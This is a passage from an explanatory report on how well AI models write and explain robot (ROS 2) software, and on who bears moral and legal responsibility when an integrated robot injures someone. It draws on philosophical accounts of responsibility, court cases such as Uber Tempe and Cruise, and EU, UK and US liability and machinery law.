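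Of 3,237 attempts by all the models, 26.1% did not build and 56.5% built but failed when the nodes ran. In one case, a program was supposed to request a list of music albums and then the titles on each. The AI's version used valid ROS 2 commands but sent only one request. A compiler cannot find that mistake, because the code is valid and its only error is that it doesn't send the requests the other node requires.

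The low scores partly reflect the rules of the test. The models could not change the list of packages that each program needed, so some failed because they used a package that was not on the list. A human programmer would normally add it. The models also had to answer without running anything. When Zhao and colleagues let Opus 4.6 read the error messages and try again up to three times, it solved 49.1% of the tasks.

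Newer models do better when given realistic working conditions. Haratian and colleagues gave AI agents 236 real problems from robotics projects, with the complete code and an hour for each. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 56.5% and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 54.1%. Both did worse on ROS 2 systems than on libraries of robot algorithms. Opus solved 48.5% of the ROS 2 problems and 69.8% of the library problems. The difficulty of joining components may partly explain the gap, but the programming language could also explain it, because most of the ROS 2 fixes were in C++ and all the library fixes were in Python.

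A solution counted as a success if it passed the project's own tests, but robot projects often lack suitable tests. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that only 15 of 156 run-time bugs in the ROBUST collection came with one. In Tuzikov's 99 simulated tests of AI repairs, no repair fixed the original fault while breaking something else that the simulation checked. This is reassuring about side effects, although fake repairs also passed the simulation.

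None of these studies counts the interaction faults that AI-written code has caused in working robots, or compares them with the faults in human-written code.

### Understanding code that an AI wrote

If an AI writes a component, the engineer who requested it may not know how it works. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured this in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* with 35 students, academics and professional programmers. Participants wrote one short Java program themselves and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then secretly added faults to both programs, and to a third that participants had never seen, and asked participants to find the faults.

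| Code | Faults found | Estimated time per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

The participants understood AI-assisted code less well than their own, but much better than unfamiliar code. Robot builders already download most of their navigation software and drivers without reading them, so an engineer who replaces a downloaded package with AI-assisted code may understand the robot better than before. But a newly generated component lacks a popular package's maintainers, who can answer questions, and its thousands of users, who report faults.

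The programs were tiny, and the participants had to paste the AI's answers into their own work. Engineers who let an agent write an entire component may learn less. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who built a website with a coding agent remembered much less about their code than students who used a chatbot. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found that an AI assistant helped people change an existing program more successfully but did not improve their understanding of it. Neither experiment involved robots.

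### Could an AI understand the whole robot?

An AI might be able to read all the code in a large robot, which no engineer has time to do. In *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?*, Duits, El Moutaouakil and Malavolta (2026) asked each of nine models 1,230 questions about which nodes, topics and services three simulated ROS 2 systems contained and how they connected. Only 300 of the 11,070 answers were wrong, and 249 of those were about the largest system, a robot arm with 40 nodes and 402 connections.

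The researchers gave the models a complete map of the connections, extracted from the running system, so the models did not have to work them out from code. An ordinary program can use such a map to answer the same questions without mistakes. The experiment shows that AI models can explain a robot's structure in plain language, which could help a new engineer, but not that they can find an interaction missing from the map, such as two nodes slowing each other down on a shared processor.

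Finding the relevant code in a large project is a separate skill. In *Codebase-Memory* (2026), Vogel, Meyer-Eschenbach and colleagues tested AI tools on 31 general software projects. An agent that searched for files and opened them as needed scored 92% on their measure of answer quality. According to *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026), giving a model an entire project at once can make its answers worse. So even if all of a robot's code fits into a model's input, the model may not connect the right parts.

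There is still good reason to expect AI to help. If a car like Alice tilts forward by 4 degrees when it brakes, a horizontal lidar beam 1.5 metres above the road will hit the ground about 21 metres ahead. An engineer who thought to ask where the beam would land could work it out in a minute. An AI could work through thousands of such questions and simulate each effect that looked dangerous, and a false alarm would use only some computing time.

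Dan's experiments give this idea some support. A simulator's predictions helped AI models identify faults, but the models were choosing from a list of possible causes. No published research has tested whether an AI can find an unsuspected interaction in a complete robot before it causes a failure. The AI would need the robot's mechanical drawings as well as its code. If a VLA controls the robot, much of the robot's behaviour will depend on the model's weights, so reading the code will not reveal it.

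## Who is responsible when no one engineer could have foreseen the harm?

Even a full explanation of an accident does not settle who is responsible for it. Suppose the delivery robot with the kerb guard and the crowding guard is waiting at a crossing when a child comes up close behind it. The guards' commands conflict, the robot jolts backwards, and the child falls and breaks her wrist. One company sold the kerb guard and another sold the crowding guard, and both guards worked as their makers had promised. Volunteers wrote the motor driver, which carries out the latest command it receives, and published it for free. An integrator joined the parts and sold the robot to a delivery company, whose remote supervisor was watching seven other robots at the time.

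This difficulty is usually called the *problem of many hands*, the subtitle of political theorist Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She identified four barriers to accountability, which Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, summarises. Robots face all of them:

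- Many people contribute, so each can point to the others.
- Developers regard bugs as unavoidable, which makes a bug seem to be nobody's fault.
- People blame the computer. The official explanation for the stranded Baidu robotaxis in Wuhan, for example, was a "system failure".
- Companies own software without accepting liability for it. Open-source licences also disclaim liability, and ROS packages typically come "as is", without a warranty.

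Courts can overrule a licence, and a company can stop treating bugs as bad luck. Reducing the number of contributors is harder, because few companies could build such a robot alone.

### Cause, ignorance and excuses

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, gives the usual conditions for blaming somebody. The person's act or omission must have helped to cause the outcome, and they must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Everyone connected with the child's injury can offer an excuse.

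| Contributor | Did their work help to cause the injury? | Excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the kerb guard | yes | did not know that another guard would command the same motor |
| Maker of the crowding guard | yes | the same |
| Volunteers who wrote the motor driver | yes | never saw this robot |
| Integrator | yes | tested both guards, and both worked |
| Remote supervisor | only if she could have stopped the robot | had less than a second to react |

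Thompson argues that ignorance is no excuse if it results from negligence, and that managers can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Nobody foresaw this child at this kerb, but telephone engineers described conflicts between separately tested features more than twenty years ago, and anyone who connects two guards to one motor can expect them to conflict sometimes.

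The integrator's ignorance is therefore a poor excuse. The volunteers have a better one, because they could not know what people would connect to their driver. The responsibility of the guards' makers depends largely on whether they warned the integrator that each guard needed sole control of the motor.

Thompson also rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. Suppose either of two managers can approve the robot for sale, and both do. Neither approval was necessary, because the other would have been enough, so a strict test of causation would excuse both managers. Under Thompson's test, an act is a cause if it would have been necessary had the other sufficient act not occurred, so both approvals count as causes.

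He accepts that this approach has a limit, because each individual's fair share of the blame may add up to much less than the harm. Skipping one test is a small lapse, and so is writing a driver that obeys the latest command, but together they could kill someone.

### Machines that keep learning

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody is to blame for the harm some machines cause. An ordinary machine's manual describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control over it. The operator is responsible for the consequences if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. This way of assigning responsibility no longer works when a machine keeps learning during use, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.

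One of Matthias's examples is a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a small child. He thought it would be unjust to blame people for behaviour they could not control, and unrealistic to give up such machines. He called the result a *responsibility gap*.

This is different from the problem of many hands. The two guards at the kerb do not learn, and an engineer who knew about both could have predicted the conflict. One person working alone, however, could build a robot dog that learns to gallop. The argument is also weaker for a network whose weights stay fixed after release, because the developer can at least test the exact version that customers will use.

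If a company expects one in 1,000 of its robot dogs to injure a child each year and sells 10,000, it can expect about ten injuries a year. It cannot tell which dogs will cause them, but it is still responsible for deciding to sell dogs with that risk. Matthias seems too quick to dismiss this kind of statistical knowledge on the grounds that an average does not guarantee what any one machine will do. He allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without adequate warnings, but treats this as a separate matter.

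Lin and colleagues mention that the machine itself could be held responsible. But a robot has no money to compensate the child and would lose nothing by being found at fault.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. People already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, and society bears the cost. It is harder to accept that nobody is at fault when a child is injured, although her medical bills can be paid without finding anyone to blame.

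### The person nearest the machine

Elish worries more that blame will fall on the wrong person than that it will disappear. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made serious mistakes, but they needed to know the cooling water level, and the control room had no direct indicator of it. Early newspaper headlines blamed human error. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine involved in six known overdose accidents in the 1980s. The technicians could not tell that it had malfunctioned. The accidents became public nearly two years after the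 first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

The fatal Uber crash in Tempe is a good test of her idea because the courts have since dealt with it. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) reviewed the case and found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Uber settled with the victim's family (Meyer, 2019). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that prosecutors charged the car's operator with negligent homicide in September 2020.

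NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program while the television show played on a different phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had left her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that her only job was to watch the road.

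The operator only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had time to start reacting, so the operator had some control, and she was responsible for not watching the road. But Uber's decisions about staffing, supervision and the Volvo's own brakes also contributed to the death, and she was the only person convicted. Elish's idea fits the criminal outcome better than it fits the NTSB's report, which also criticised Uber and Arizona's regulators.

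Cruise had no operator in the car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the consequences fell on the company. It lost its California permits and, in November 2024, agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal regulators a false report about the accident. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that when a robot company adds a human supervisor who cannot realistically prevent an accident, her main effect may be to take the blame for it. The person watching eight delivery robots would be in that position at the kerb.

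### Choosing someone in advance

Thompson proposes that, before anything goes wrong, an organisation should make named people responsible for how it is designed. If they fail to correct a dangerous arrangement and it leads to an accident, it will be clear whom to hold responsible, even if many people contributed. In a robot company, one engineer could be responsible for finding every case in which two components command the same motor.

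Thompson thinks such overseers need both independence and knowledge. The two can conflict, because the people who know a system best often depend on the colleagues they are supposed to check. Uber's head of operations had neither when he assessed the risks of an operation he ran himself.

An overseer without authority could also become a new moral crumple zone. If the engineer responsible for conflicts at the motor cannot delay the robot's launch, her title only makes her easier to blame.

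Another possibility is to hold the whole organisation responsible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* lists the manufacture of unsafe products among the harms that have drawn philosophers to this idea. Thompson objects that blaming only the organisation treats careful and careless members alike. He still supports fining organisations, which does not require deciding whether a company can be a moral agent.

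Robots add a difficulty because their contributors, unlike those in most of his examples, may not belong to one organisation. The makers of the two guards, the integrator and the volunteers have no common management that could have prevented the conflict, and no shared funds to pay for the resulting harm.

### Paying without proving fault

Many legal systems avoid some of these problems through *strict liability*, which requires a manufacturer to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody was careless. This separates compensation from blame, whereas Matthias deliberately discusses the two together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that focusing on who must pay can obscure other parts of responsibility, such as the duty to explain what happened. For the child's family, though, compensation may be the most urgent part.

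The EU has had strict liability for products since 1985. Its new law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), explicitly includes software and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Many summaries give 9 December, which was the date until a correction in May 2026.

A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test concerns the robot and not the conduct of its builders, so the family does not have to find out who made a mistake. Several rules matter for a robot with many contributors:

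- The robot's manufacturer is liable for the whole product, including any defective component that it installed or allowed someone else to install.
- A component's maker is also liable if the component was itself defective and made the robot defective. It can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the robot's design or from the robot maker's instructions.
- The directive does not apply to open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.
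- If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them. That company can then try to recover a share from the others.

Together, these rules put most of the risk on the integrator. That makes sense because the integrator can test the complete robot and choose its components. But a component maker has less reason to be careful if it never has to pay. The directive allows an integrator to agree not to reclaim money from a small software company, which protects small suppliers but gives them even less reason to be careful.

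A component can meet its specification and still be legally defective. Courts have to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. If the maker of the crowding guard sold it for robots in general, a court might decide that the maker should have allowed for a second guard on the same motor.

The integrator could avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, regardless of what its own engineers knew. This defence would probably fail in the kerb case, because an analyst using STPA could have found the conflict. It might work better for a strange movement by a learned controller, though the integrator would have to show that existing tests could not have revealed the problem.

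The directive also prevents a manufacturer from reducing its liability to an injured person because a third party, such as a safety driver, contributed to the accident. That liability may fall if the injured person was partly at fault.

Proving a defect in a robot that few people understand could be expensive. A family with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. If technical complexity makes the claim excessively difficult to prove even with the evidence, the family only has to show that a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, is likely, and the court must then presume it. DataGuidance notes that a claimant does not have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show this difficulty. The company can still try to disprove the presumption. Nobody yet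 knows how much evidence courts will require for "likely", because the rules have not started to apply.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from software under its control or from its failure to supply a safety update.

Each country must put the directive into its own law. The German parliament passed its version in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament as of 4 December. Until Austria passes its own law, an injured person there may be unable to rely on the new rules against a private company.

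### Rules before an accident

The EU's Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It will require manufacturers to assess the risks of a complete machine, reduce them and declare that the machine meets the safety requirements before they sell it. Software that performs a safety function can count as a safety component in its own right, so both guards would probably count if their makers sold them separately.

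A breach of the regulation can make it easier for the child's family to get compensation, although the regulation itself provides none. If the family shows that the robot did not meet a mandatory requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, the court presumes that the robot was defective.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 resembles Thompson's proposal in requiring someone to accept responsibility in advance. Each authorised self-driving vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, such as the car's maker or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. If nobody on board is acting as that person, a licensed operator takes on duties such as supervising the vehicle. Companies can be prosecuted for withholding safety information or giving false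 information.

The immunity would not have protected the operator in Tempe, because it applies only to authorised vehicles while they drive themselves, and Uber's car was a test vehicle that relied on her to intervene. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer of a self-driving car pays an injured person first and can then seek the money from whoever was responsible.

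The United States has no comparable national system. Federal regulators collect crash reports and oversee recalls, while injured people usually rely on state law. Courts in many states consider a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have been safer. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a component's maker is liable if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the product and the integration made the product defective. Courts have disagreed about whether software alone counts as a product.

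Juries can also divide responsibility between a driver and a company, which the prosecution in Tempe did not do. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one third responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system, and the driver two thirds responsible. Tesla said it would appeal.

### Who answers for the broken wrist?

The delivery robot would lead to different answers under these approaches, although the integrator appears in most of them.

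| Approach | Who would probably answer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's conditions for personal blame | the integrator's managers | they should have expected conflicts of this kind |
| Matthias's responsibility gap | does not apply | neither guard learns |
| Elish's moral crumple zone | the remote supervisor, in public opinion | she was the nearest human operator |
| Thompson's design responsibility | the person in charge of conflicts, if there was one | finding this conflict was part of the job |
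| EU product liability | the integrator, and possibly a guard's maker | the complete robot was unsafe |
| EU Machinery Regulation | the integrator, to the authorities | its risk assessment missed the conflict |
| British law | the robot's producer, under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 | the 2024 act is designed for authorised road vehicles |
| US state law | the integrator, and a guard's maker if it helped with integration | a robot that stopped would have been safer |

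The volunteers would probably owe nothing under the EU directive. In every jurisdiction, the delivery company could also face a claim if it had been careless, for example by ignoring earlier reports of juddering.

Liability could shift if the integrator had sold the robot with only the kerb guard, and the delivery company had added the crowding guard without the integrator's consent before sending the robot out. If that counts as a substantial modification, EU law would treat the delivery company as the manufacturer. The integrator could then argue that the defect did not exist when it sold the robot. To decide who is liable, a court would need to know who installed the crowding guard and when.

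### Versions, ingredients and commands

A version record would answer that question if it listed every change to the robot's software and settings, with the date and the person who approved it. For a learned controller, the record would also need to identify the network's weights and the settings file used to convert its outputs into movements. Under the Machinery Regulation, when safety software is installed after a machine goes on sale, manufacturers must make it possible to trace the version for five years after each installation.

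Investigators also need an inventory of the components that a company's own and purchased parts depend on. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require a *software bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of a product's software components. The list need only cover the top level of dependencies, so a robot's list might include a navigation package but omit a library that the package uses. This omission could be serious for ROS packages, which have seldom specified exact versions of their dependencies.

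Some of the act's duties already apply. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a severe security incident or a weakness that attackers are exploiting. A conflict between two guards would not trigger this duty, because it doesn't involve an attack on the robot.

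Version records and inventories describe what was installed, but investigators also need an event log to reconstruct what the robot did. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. This *ethical black box* would continuously record the robot's sensor data and relevant internal states so that investigators could work out how and why the robot caused an accident.

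If the robot at the kerb logged only its average speed each second, the log would show it moving backwards but not the alternating commands. Investigators would need a record of every command to the motor, when it arrived and which guard sent it. Publishing in ROS is anonymous, so a recording of the motor's topic might not identify the sender unless the integrator had arranged for that.

Commands take up little space. The two guards send 30 commands per second between them. If each command takes 50 bytes, a robot working ten hours a day would produce about 20 gigabytes of them in a year. A camera that records 3 megabytes per second would produce 108 gigabytes a day, so the company might keep pictures only from around the time of an incident. If the recorder saves pictures only after a hard impact, there may be none of a gentle jolt that knocks over a child.

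Even with a recorder, people would have to trust whoever holds the data, which was also a problem in the Cruise investigation. An independent copy would help, but cameras on a pavement record many people not involved in an accident, so somebody has to control who can see the footage.

The company also has to keep the records long enough. For some autonomous machines, the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to enable the recording of safety-related decisions and to keep those data for one year, mainly to show the authorities that the machine meets the rules. Under the product liability directive, an injured person generally has three years to start a claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A company could therefore delete the log of the child's accident after a year, as the regulation allows, and have no log to show a court in the second year.
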